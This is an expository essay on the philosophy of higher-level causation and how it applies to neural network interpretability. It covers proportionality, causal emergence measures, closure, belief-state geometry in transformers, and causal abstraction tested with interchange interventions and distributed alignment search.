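The particular realiser is the cause of B, and the higher-level M is not, if only the realiser makes the difference to B. This happens when B does not occur in some of the nearest situations where M has another realiser, or when B also occurs in some of the nearest situations without M. If someone rewired the toy model so that s2 led to compliance, s1 would be the cause of refusal and "s1 or s2" would not. Similarly, if a pigeon pecked only at crimson, the target's being crimson would be the cause of its pecking.

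This depends on which situations count as near. Suppose s2 occurs only on requests very unlike the actual one, and any small change to the actual request moves the model from s1 to s3. Then s1 and "s1 or s2" both pass the test, and neither excludes the other. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) objects that the account therefore leaves a free parameter unexplained. List and Menzies leave the choice of near situations partly to context and to the standards of each science, and suggest that sciences above physics usually require a cause to survive changes in its realiser. In a patching experiment, the researcher effectively sets the parameter by choosing which prompts supply the replacement activity. A researcher who claims that a higher-level variable caused a refusal should therefore describe those prompts.

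Kim gives a different reply, that causing something means producing it and that difference-making is a weaker relation. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained production clearly enough to use it here. Kim's reply would also rule out weights and attention heads as causes, since they are patterns in a chip's voltages.

List and Menzies reach the strongest conclusion in favour of higher levels. Where their condition holds, the higher-level property is a cause and its realiser isn't, so it is a mistake to cite the realiser as the cause. They stress that whether the condition holds is an empirical question for each system.

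### When low-level detail becomes irrelevant

Woodward reaches a weaker conclusion. He calls low-level details conditionally irrelevant to an effect if they influence it when considered alone, but stop doing so once an intervention has fixed the higher-level variable. Any change to the details compatible with that variable's value must then leave the effect unchanged. This condition is much stricter than multiple realisation, which allows the details to keep influencing the effect.

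Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the effect being explained. If s1 produces a curt refusal and s2 an apologetic one, which of them occurs is irrelevant to whether the toy model refuses but relevant to how it words the refusal.

Lower-level details are rarely completely irrelevant, and Woodward allows for approximations. Almost all the molecular arrangements compatible with a gas's temperature, pressure and volume lead to the same large-scale behaviour, though a few do not. He quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who point out that if such details generally mattered, nobody could model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. In some systems the details do matter, and then no coarse description will work, even if researchers need one. Woodward expects much of psychology to fall in between, with facts about neurons remaining relevant even when the psychological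 variables are fixed, so that an explanation using both is better than a purely psychological one. *Autonomy generalised* develops this into an account in which higher levels can be partly independent, with only some lower-level details mattering.

For Woodward, a good higher-level explanation is no worse than a lower-level one, but not necessarily better. A full table for the toy model would show that s1 and s2 lead to refusal and s3 and s4 to compliance. The table is longer than "s1 or s2 leads to refusal", but it leaves nothing out and implies nothing false. Proportionality therefore counts against explaining the refusal by "s1 or not", but not against the table.

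The coarser variable is useful because the table is usually unavailable. Woodward counts something as an explanation only if someone can actually set it out. In the 1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory from which it presumably follows. People need the coarser description because of their own limits, but whether it leaves out anything that matters depends on the system. For networks, researchers have every weight and can compute any single output exactly, but they lack a low-level account of how the output depends on the states across all the inputs they care about.

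### Which variables to allow

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality can't determine a level unless something else first limits the variables. She criticizes an earlier version of Woodward's rule, which required each value of the cause to correspond to its own value of the effect. She considers a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so this variable satisfies the rule, which then gives no reason to prefer red. The equivalent in the toy model is a variable whose only values are s1 and s3. Many patching experiments test this kind of variable, because they compare one original prompt with one altered prompt.

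Franklin-Hall thinks the obvious repair, requiring the variable's values to cover every way the effect could come about, leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose the pigeon would also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. "A red target or food or tickling or stimulation" would then count as a better cause than "a red target", because it covers more possibilities. By the same reasoning, an ecologist explaining a fall in the number of rabbits would have to cite foxes or floods or hunters or influenza or an earthquake, rather than just foxes. She writes that such explanations cause "explanatory hypoxia" because they give so little information about what actually happened.

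She also considers requiring stability, meaning that a causal relation should still hold when background conditions change. This doesn't rule out the long list. The list depends on the background conditions of every item in it, but someone can write those conditions into the variable, as in "a red target and enough light, or food and moving air, or …". The resulting relation holds under all conditions and is even less informative.

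Woodward accepts the first objection and changes his rule. He now holds that, among the explanations researchers can state, they should prefer the one that represents more of what the effect depends on. The scarlet–cyan variable now ranks below red because it omits how Sophie responds to crimson or blue.

He replies to the second objection that the long list combines things that should be separate variables. Two variables are distinct if every combination of their values is possible. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon whatever the colour of the target, and a blindfold blocks the effect of the colour but not of the tickling. Combining colour and tickling into one variable hides those facts. Scarlet and crimson, however, are values of one variable, because the target can't be both at once.

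Woodward's test works well for the toy model. States s1 and s2 exclude each other, so they can be grouped. If the model also refused whenever a separate keyword filter detected a banned word, the filter would be a distinct variable, since it could respond in any of the four states. The test is harder to apply to real networks because many features can be active together. Suppose one feature represents violence, another represents fraud, and either one leads to refusal. A request can involve both, so they are two variables by this test, and merging them into "harmful" hides the fact that one could be disabled without the other. The merged variable would need further justification, such as a later step in the network that responds to both features in the same way.

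Franklin-Hall ends with two possible ways to limit the variables. One is to allow only those that correspond to natural properties, but she suspects that this would amount to copying whatever scientists already do. The other is a practical limit, such as the philosopher John Campbell's suggestion that explanations should use variables that people can currently manipulate. That would exclude very little in a neural network, where an experimenter can set any combination of activations. Franklin-Hall does not deny that some higher-level explanations are objectively better, but she argues that proportionality, even with these additions, cannot show that they are. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) acknowledged that philosophers have found proportionality difficult to state clearly and consistently.

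### One case or many

Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, argues that a higher-level explanation can be objectively better when we want to explain a type of event. Sober had used smoking and its several carcinogens to argue that more detail never makes an explanation worse. Ross replies that Sober considered a single smoker's cancer, whereas multiple realisation concerns many cases of the same kind. Any one carcinogen causes only some of the lung cancers in a population, so citing it explains too little. Changing whether people smoke would control nearly all the cases that the carcinogens cause. Ross calls how many of the cases a cause controls the scope of its control, and compares it to variance explained in statistics.

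The toy model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose all four states are equally common and refusal counts as 1 and compliance as 0. Half the requests end in refusal, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Learning whether the state is s1 removes all uncertainty in a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, a third of the requests still end in refusal:

remaining variance = ¾ × (⅓ × ⅔) ≈ 0.167

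"s1 or not" explains a third of the variance, and "s1 or s2" explains all of it. The first figure depends on how common each state is. Effective information removes this dependence by setting the state at random.

The full table also explains all the variance, so Ross needs a separate argument against listing every low-level cause. She notes that biologists don't explain retinitis pigmentosa, an eye disease, by listing the 75 to 300 mutations that can cause it. She also argues that it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on such a list, and that the list doesn't explain why so many different causes have the same effect. Her point about intervention is weak for neural networks, since an experimenter can put the network into each state on the list in turn. Her point about the shared effect is stronger. It also applies to "s1 or s2" if the two states have nothing in common except that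 they lead to refusal. Laws about jade face the same problem, because jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

In retinitis pigmentosa, the mutations share a later step, the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina. Biologists call such a step a final common pathway. It can lie at any level, from a single molecule to a network of neurons. In the toy model, s1 and s2 might both activate one attention head in a later layer, which then starts the refusal. That head would explain refusal in both states, even though it is a circuit component rather than a higher-level variable like "s1 or s2". The violence and fraud features might also activate a shared component. Ross holds that once researchers have chosen a type of event to explain, there is an objective answer to which cause has the widest control and the best fit. But that cause is not always at a higher level, so multiple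 realisation does not guarantee that the higher level is independent.

In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), the philosopher Angela Potochnik argues that science aims at understanding, which people gain by grasping causal patterns. Any event is part of many real causal patterns, but people can grasp only a few, and which one explains the event depends on what the audience wants to understand. A good explanation may therefore leave out other influences, or describe them inaccurately, to make the relevant pattern easier to see. In an earlier paper, *Levels of Explanation Reconceived* (2010), she denied that higher-level explanations are always more general, because explanations at different levels generalise in different ways. For example, a circuit found in one model might apply to every task on which that model uses it, while a refusal rule might apply to many models but only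 one task.

Potochnik's view doesn't make explanation arbitrary, because a pattern must be true whoever the audience is. Someone deciding whether to deploy the toy model may need to know which requests lead to s1 or s2, while an engineer planning to remove some attention heads needs to know which heads carry those states. Ross could treat these as two different things to explain, each with its own best cause. The two views differ when people ask about the same thing and two patterns cover the cases equally well. Suppose that "the request is harmful" and "this head is active" both account for every refusal. Both patterns then meet Ross's criterion of scope equally well, and on Potochnik's view the audience's purpose determines which one to use.

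## Measuring whether a coarser description gains causal information

Proportionality compares candidate causes one at a time. In 2013, Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a score for whole descriptions of a system, so that researchers could compare a fine description with a coarse one. In some systems the coarse description scored higher, a result they called causal emergence. If the score measures causation, a researcher could prefer a higher-level description of a network without appealing to anyone's purposes.

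### Effective information

The score is effective information, which measures in bits how much setting a system's state at random determines its next state. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, describes the experiment behind it. Someone puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and records which state follows. Then:

effective information = entropy of the average next-state distribution − average entropy of each state's own next-state distribution

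Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for an outcome that is certain, 1 for a fair coin toss, and log₂ *n* for *n* equally likely outcomes. The first term measures how varied the next states are over the whole experiment. The second measures how much of that variety is noise, the uncertainty that remains when the starting state is known.

A light switch that always works has 1 bit of effective information. Suppose the bulb instead fails to light 20% of the time when the switch is up, and never lights when it is down. Averaged over both settings, the bulb is on 40% of the time, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits when the switch is up and zero when it is down, an average of 0.36 bits. Subtracting this average from 0.97 gives 0.61 bits of effective information.

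Grouping states can raise the score by removing noise. Suppose a system has four states, where states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 always leads to itself. Averaged over all four starting states, each next state has a probability of ¼, so the first term is 2 bits. States 1 to 3 each have an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits and state 4 has none, so the second term is 1.19 bits. The effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. If we group states 1 to 3 as "A" and call state 4 "B", A always leads to A and B always leads to B, so the coarse description scores 1 bit.

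Grouping can also raise the score without noise, if several states have the same effect. Suppose states 1 to 7 of an eight-state system all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. The second term is zero, so the score is the entropy of the average next-state distribution. That distribution is ⅞ for state 1 and ⅛ for state 8, which gives 0.54 bits. As before, grouping states 1 to 7 leaves two states that each lead to themselves, and the score rises to 1 bit. In a larger example, Hoel starts from six deterministic logic gates with 2.43 bits of effective information and finds a coarser description with 3 bits.

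Ordinary neural networks are deterministic. The same weights and text always produce the same activations and next-token probabilities, and chance enters only when the system draws a token from those probabilities. A coarser description therefore has no noise to remove inside the network, so it can gain causal information only by grouping states that have the same effect. Such states are common. For example, a ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input.

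### Changing the experiment

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, uses the eight-state example to argue that the gain is only a matter of normalisation. The fine description scores 0.54 bits when all eight states are equally likely, which makes A seven times as likely as B. The coarse description scores 1 bit when A and B are equally likely. These are two different experiments. If both descriptions use the same one, they do equally well:

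| How often the experimenter sets each state | Bits from knowing the exact state | Bits from knowing only A or B |
|---|---|---|
| All eight states equally often | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| A and B equally often | 1 | 1 |

The claimed gain comes from comparing the top left number with the bottom right one. The four-state example works the same way, since its coarse description also scores 0.81 bits if A is three times as likely as B. Aaronson adds that this result was almost inevitable, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out its group.

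Hoel replied in The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence* that if the coarse experiment had to copy the fine one, measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would require counting the arrangements of atoms that make up "up" and "down", which nobody does. Hoel also argued that running the coarse experiment on the fine states causes the opposite problem, because an experimenter who sets A and B equally often has already grouped the states.

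The reply is a good defence of testing A and B equally often, but it doesn't show that the coarse description contains causation that the fine one lacks, because the exact state also gives a full bit in that experiment. Hoel's own account of the mathematics supports this. He compares a system to a communication channel, which carries more information for some choices of input than for others. The most it can carry is its capacity, which is 1 bit in both examples. A coarse description helps the experimenter find inputs that come closer to that limit. In *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021), Thomas Varley and Hoel accept that coarser description never increases the total information a system's past carries about its future. They argue that it can change the form of that information, so that more of it is available only from several variables taken together.

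Hoel thinks a better criticism is that nobody has proved effective information to be the right measure of causation. This matters in the toy chat model, where two of the four states lead to refusal and two to compliance. Setting the states at random gives 1 bit about the response, and so does setting "s1 or s2" against "s3 or s4", so grouping the states gains nothing. If training had produced two more states that lead to refusal, the fine description would score 0.92 bits and the coarse one would still score 1. The coarse description would then gain because more states lead to refusal than to compliance, even though the rule about what leads to refusal is equally good in both cases.

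In a real network, the uniform distribution also gives most of its weight to layer activations that no prompt would produce, so an average over it is weak evidence of how the network handles text.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replaced effective information with two simpler quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given the cause. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when the cause does not occur. A description's score is the average of each, added together, minus 1. There is also a version based on entropy, which works out as:

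score = effective information / log₂(number of states)

Dividing effective information by the number of bits needed to name a state removes the advantage that descriptions with many states had under the old measure. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state moves at random within its own group. Effective information is 1 bit both before and after grouping, so there is no emergence under the 2013 theory, but the new score rises from ⅓ to 1.

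The new theory also no longer identifies a single best level. It merges states step by step and credits each step with whatever it adds to the score. In one eight-state example, the score rises from 0.66 to 1 as four states with identical behaviour merge, and further merging adds nothing. The finest description keeps its own share of the credit, so this is a weaker claim for higher levels than the 2013 theory makes, and weaker than List and Menzies's account, in which a higher-level cause can exclude its realiser. Hoel measures how evenly the gains are spread over the steps. A system with structure at intermediate levels scored 2.07 bits on this measure, compared with 1.67 for a similar system whose gains came mostly from the last step. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) develops the idea that a system can have a hierarchy of levels that contribute to its causal workings.

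Hoel argues that the new theory avoids the objection about distributions because the gains remain when both descriptions use the frequencies that actually occur. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) had already found gains in over a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics and psychology, most of which combine sufficiency and necessity. In many systems, though, especially those with no uncertainty at the fine level, the fine description did better.

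In the entropy version, however, the gain under matched distributions comes from dividing the same information by a smaller number. When all eight states of the deterministic example are set equally often, both descriptions carry 0.54 bits, but the fine one scores 0.54/3 = 0.18 and the coarse one 0.54/1 = 0.54. The score measures how little unused detail a description contains, so it is close to a numerical form of proportionality. A higher score is a good reason to choose a coarse description, but it is not evidence of extra causal power.

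### Closure

A different criterion is whether the coarse description is closed, meaning that finer detail would not improve its predictions about its own future. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a program that computes c = a + b, where the states of individual transistors affect c only through a and b. Woodward's conditional irrelevance is a similar idea, applied to one effect at a time.

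In the four-state example, grouping states 1 to 3 gives a closed description, because the system always stays in that group whichever of the three states it is in. Grouping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 does not give a closed description, because the system leaves the second group with probability ⅔ if it is in state 3 and never if it is in state 4. Knowing the exact state would therefore improve the prediction.

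For systems whose future depends on their past as well as their present, Rosas and colleagues use computational mechanics, a theory of how much information about its past a process must store to generate its behaviour. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Causal states are the coarsest summary of the past that loses no predictive power. A coarse process has two sets of causal states, one that groups its own histories and one that groups the detailed histories underneath. Both sets predict only the coarse future. Rosas and colleagues call the process causally closed if the two sets match, and they prove that this happens exactly when the detailed history adds no information about the coarse future beyond what the coarse history provides.

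They also define computational closure. A process's causal states and the rules for moving between them form an abstract machine. A coarse description is computationally closed if merging states of the fine process's machine yields the coarse process's machine. The coarse process then carries out an identifiable part of the whole computation. For any coarse variable that is a function of the system's current state, causal closure implies computational closure, but not vice versa.

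One of their examples is a Hopfield network, whose on/off neurons store several patterns in their connections. The network's current state affects each neuron's input only through how closely that state matches each stored pattern. A list of those matches therefore predicts its own future as well as the states of all the neurons do. Many combinations of neuron states produce the same list, so the network is a case of multiple realisation in which the higher-level description is exact.

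Closure is easy to satisfy, though. A variable that always equals 1 satisfies it because it predicts itself perfectly, and a stream of pure noise does because no further detail helps to predict it. Hoel objects that closure only identifies valid compressions and doesn't measure what each contributes. Rosas and colleagues can partly answer this by setting aside constants and pure noise as trivial, since the machine for either has only one state. Several closed descriptions usually remain, and Rosas and colleagues treat them as levels of a hierarchy. The four-state system, for example, has one with two groups and another that merges only states 1 and 2.

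The two approaches can be combined by using closure to determine which descriptions are acceptable and another measure to rank them. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), choosing the description with the most effective information ignores how far it departs from closure, and later methods add a requirement about predictive accuracy. Hoel's 2025 theory also discards coarse descriptions that are inconsistent with the fine dynamics.

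Closure has a causal meaning only if researchers observe the whole system and its probabilities stay the same under intervention. Researchers can observe neural networks much more completely than brains. It is less certain that the probabilities stay the same, because a description that is closed on ordinary prompts may not stay closed when an experimenter creates a combination of activations that no prompt produces.

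### A trained network that becomes independent of its parts

In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) tracked two related measures while training a network to predict the next step of chaotic systems. The network had 500 units with fixed random connections and a small trained layer that compressed the units' activity into ten numbers. Rajpal and Goodman trained versions with 100 different settings of the fixed part.

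One measure tracked how independent the compressed representation was of those settings, with 1 meaning that it carried no detectable information about them. It rose from 0.78 to 0.96, with half the change complete by about epoch 8 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The other measure was the information the representation carried about its own next state, minus the information the individual units carried about that state. It fell at first, then recovered and reached half of its eventual rise around epoch 40. The representation therefore made half its gain in independence about 32 epochs before it made half its gain in predictive information relative to the units.

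The results support multiple realisation better than they support emergence. When Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the training targets, the independence measure still rose to about 0.85, so part of the rise did not come from learning the task. The self-prediction measure was below zero throughout, and only a positive value would have been enough to establish emergence. Rajpal and Goodman expected negative values because, with 500 units, the subtraction counts shared information many times, so they interpret only changes in the measure.

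### Belief states in transformers

Computational mechanics has had more influence on interpretability through its account of prediction. Suppose a hidden process generates text by cycling through three steps: write 0, write 1, write a random digit. A reader who starts partway through doesn't know which step comes next, and can only assign a probability to each. These probabilities are the reader's belief state. After "00", the reader knows the next digit is 1, because the first 0 must have been the random digit.

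Different belief states can give the same prediction for the next token. After "01", the random digit must come next. After "10", the next step is equally likely to be "write 0" or "write 1". In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 3/4 chance of being 1 in the second. A model that kept only its next-token prediction would lose this difference. Belief states are higher-level variables because many different texts can lead to the same one.

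Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether small transformers keep track of belief states. When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state. For one such process, the theory predicts that these points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on that process, then used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional residual stream onto the triangle. The mapped points formed the predicted fractal, even when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The fractal vanished when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

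A second process had 36 belief states, many of which gave identical next-token predictions. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The belief-state pattern was missing from the final layer and appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers. This makes sense because the final layer only has to predict the next token.

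*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) shows that activations after the attention step form a different fractal from the one belief states predict, which appears only at the end of the network. The final layer can therefore match the prediction well even when intermediate steps follow a different rule. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes running side by side. Tracking every combination would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The models ended up using about 10. When the processes were not fully separable, the models still began by treating them as separate, even though this made them less accurate.

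All of this evidence comes from regression or from the overall shape of the activations, so, like other probing results, it doesn't show that later layers use the belief state.

### From synthetic data to language models

The true hidden variables in natural text are unknown, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. Jerpelea arranged eight activation directions in a ring and had a language model write ordinary text while pushing its activations in one of them, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text alone. Regression recovered the ideal belief state from the new model's activations with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text where the direction jumped at random, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from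 information about the current direction, and only a little from information about how the directions follow one another. The clearer evidence that the model learned the ring is that its averages for the eight directions fitted the true order better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while neither of two control models showed this result.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a full language model with no planted structure, for groups of features whose joint activity fills a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, position inside the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did in at least one of two tests. None of three randomly assembled groups passed either test. Levinson also pushed the activations towards a corner of the shape and checked whether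 the text changed accordingly. Only one of the five, a group that seems to track grammatical person, had a positive result there too. Its steering score was 0.42, not far above the best random group's 0.36, and it failed the predictive test in the interior of the shape, where a real mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

A simpler task provides stronger evidence. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model's predictions came to match the distribution's mean and spread, and its activations for different means lay along a curved path. Moving the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 shifted the predictions but also made them too spread out, while following the curved path mostly kept the spread right. The coarse variable "the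 mean is 500" therefore corresponds to a point on this path, and a researcher who assumes the path is straight will accidentally change other things. These interventions were on the last layer, so they don't show how earlier layers use the estimate. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) reports correlations of 0.65 to 0.80 in magnitude between how production models update on examples in the prompt and exact Bayesian calculations.

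Belief-state research has thus been extended to large language models, but only for a few variables. None of these studies calculates effective information or tests closure in such a model. One obstacle is the number of possible groupings. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and a layer of just 20 on/off units has over a million states. Hoel suggests shortcuts that avoid a full search, but demonstrates them on systems with eight states. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) argues that emergence normally requires a set of coarse variables with rules of their own that make the finer details unnecessary, and that most discussion of emergence in language models lacks this. The Llama result doesn't yet provide it either. That would require holding the estimated mean and spread fixed, changing the rest of the activations, and finding that the model's later predictions stayed the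 same.

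## Testing whether a network implements a higher-level algorithm

Causal abstraction defines when a coarse causal description correctly summarises a finer one. Interpretability researchers use it to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm or only gives the same answers. They set a higher-level variable inside the network and check whether the effects match what the higher-level description predicts, which is the kind of experiment the Llama study lacked.

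### Intervening and translating

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain the idea with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. For example, the answer is "yes" for two circles and two stars, and also for a circle with a square and a star with a triangle. It is "no" for two circles and a star with a triangle. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

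The definition has four parts:

1. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from other variables. The algorithm has seven variables: the four objects, B₁ ("the first pair matches"), B₂ ("the second pair matches") and the answer, C. A network is also a causal model. Its variables are its activations, and its mechanisms come from its weights.
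2. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism and holds the variable at a chosen value. If someone holds B₂ at "true", for example, C depends only on the first pair.
3. Two maps connect the levels. The alignment map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.
4. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. For every intervention *i* that ω covers:

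τ(result of running the network under *i*) = result of running the algorithm under ω(*i*)

A lookup table would pass if the experimenter intervened only on the inputs and compared only the answers. The requirement is much harder to meet when it also covers intermediate variables such as B₁. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that many published definitions of causal abstraction are versions of this equation, although researchers disagree on which version suits which situation. They also propose a stricter definition, in which each mechanism of the algorithm must correspond to its own mechanisms in the network.

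### A network that passes exactly

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand that meets the requirement. Each of its four inputs is 0 or 1, and a pair matches if its two numbers are equal. The first hidden layer has two units for each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one unit in each pair of units is above zero, so h₁ + h₂ is the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂. Call this *a*, and call the corresponding difference for the second pair *b*. A second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), *a* and *b*, and the last step combines them:

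output = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of zero means "yes", and anything above zero means "no".

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Value before the final ReLU | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Yes |

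The alignment map determines B₁ from h₁ and h₂. The first pair matches if they are (0, 0) and doesn't match if they are (1, 0) or (0, 1). The map determines B₂ from h₃ and h₄ in the same way and takes C from the output. The second-layer units do not correspond to anything in the algorithm.

Now suppose the base input, whose run the experimenter will alter, is (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no". In the network, the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the output is 0.01. The source input, which supplies the replacement activity, can be any input that begins with 0, 1, since h₁ and h₂ are then (0, 1). Copying them into the base run changes the hidden layer to (0, 1, 0, 1), which makes *a* and *b* both 1. The output falls to zero, so the network's answer becomes "yes". In the algorithm, the same swap changes B₁ from "true" to "false". B₂ is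 already "false", so the two values now match and the algorithm's answer also becomes "yes".

Every other swap of this kind matches too, because the later layers depend on the first pair only through *a*, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same *a*. In Woodward's terms, once B₁ is fixed, it is irrelevant which of its realisers is present.

No input makes h₁ and h₂ both equal to 1, but an experimenter could set them both to 1. The network would then compute as if the first pair differed by 2. An alignment map that checked only whether the two units were equal would wrongly translate this state as "the first pair matches". In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) avoid this error in their own version of the example by leaving such states untranslated. The abstraction is then exact, but only for states that some input can produce.

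### Grouping variables and re-describing them

The hand-built network is a case of constructive abstraction, in which each higher-level variable corresponds to its own group of lower-level variables. *Causal Abstraction* proves that three operations are enough to produce any such correspondence, and the equality network needs all three. One drops variables, here the second-layer units. Another merges variables, such as h₁ and h₂. The third merges values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different". Treating scarlet and crimson as "red" to explain the pigeon's pecking also merges values, so the framework covers the kind of choice that proportionality is meant to guide.

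Training rarely produces such tidy groups. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that decides whether two inputs, *p* and *q*, are both 1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 1.88. Otherwise it is at most 1.28, so the network is always right.

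Suppose an experimenter pairs h₁ with *p* and h₂ with *q*. The base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Taking *p* from the source should change the answer to "true", because both values would then be 1. But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is too low, so the network still answers "false". The algorithm is therefore not an abstraction of the network under this alignment map.

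The two units contain *p* and *q*, but on axes tilted by 20 degrees. If the experimenter rotates the pair (h₁, h₂) to undo the tilt, the new coordinates are exactly *p* and *q*. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. The network now outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention, because it changes a variable spread over several units.

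A translation, such as a rotation, is a one-to-one re-description that loses no information. An algorithm is an abstraction under translation if it is a constructive abstraction of some translated version of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as the definition of a system implementing an algorithm.

The definition is stricter when it allows fewer translations. One of their examples is a device that checks whether the first pair matches but never uses the result, and instead computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. Under one translation, the three-step algorithm is an abstraction of this device. But to imitate setting B₁ to "false", the experimenter has to overwrite the unused variable and also rewire the step that produces the answer, so that it reports whether the second pair differs. Few people would say the device works by comparing two comparisons.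 Most research on language models allows only linear translations, such as rotations. This restriction matters because, without any limit, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that performs it.

### Scoring the swaps and finding the rotation

One failed swap rules out an exact abstraction under a given alignment map. Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

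This score can be misleadingly high. The tilted network has four base inputs and four source inputs, so there are 16 possible swaps of *p*. Pairing h₁ with *p* gives the predicted answer in 15 of them, an accuracy of 94%, even though the pairing is wrong. The algorithm predicts "false" for 12 of the 16 swaps, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. An accuracy figure therefore needs a baseline.

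An experimenter can't try every possible rotation of a layer with hundreds of dimensions. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds a rotation by gradient descent, the method that also trains networks:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy.
2. Collect many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the algorithm on the base input with the variable's value taken from the source input, and record the answer.
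3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the layer's activations. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base run with those of the source run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the network's answers move closer to the recorded ones, and repeat. The network's weights and the algorithm do not change.
5. Measure interchange-intervention accuracy with the final rotation.

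Researchers have since automated more of these choices. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) describes a method that learns the higher-level model along with the maps.

### The trained equality network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the task of comparing two pairs, with a random vector standing for each object. It answered perfectly, even for objects that were not in its training data. They then looked for three possible intermediate steps and compared rotations with two ways of assigning variables to groups of neurons. One was a search over groups of neighbouring neurons, and the other was the grouping closest to the learned rotation. Chance accuracy was about 0.5, and these are the best scores in the first layer:

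| Proposed intermediate step | Rotation | Neighbouring neurons | Grouping closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object came first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

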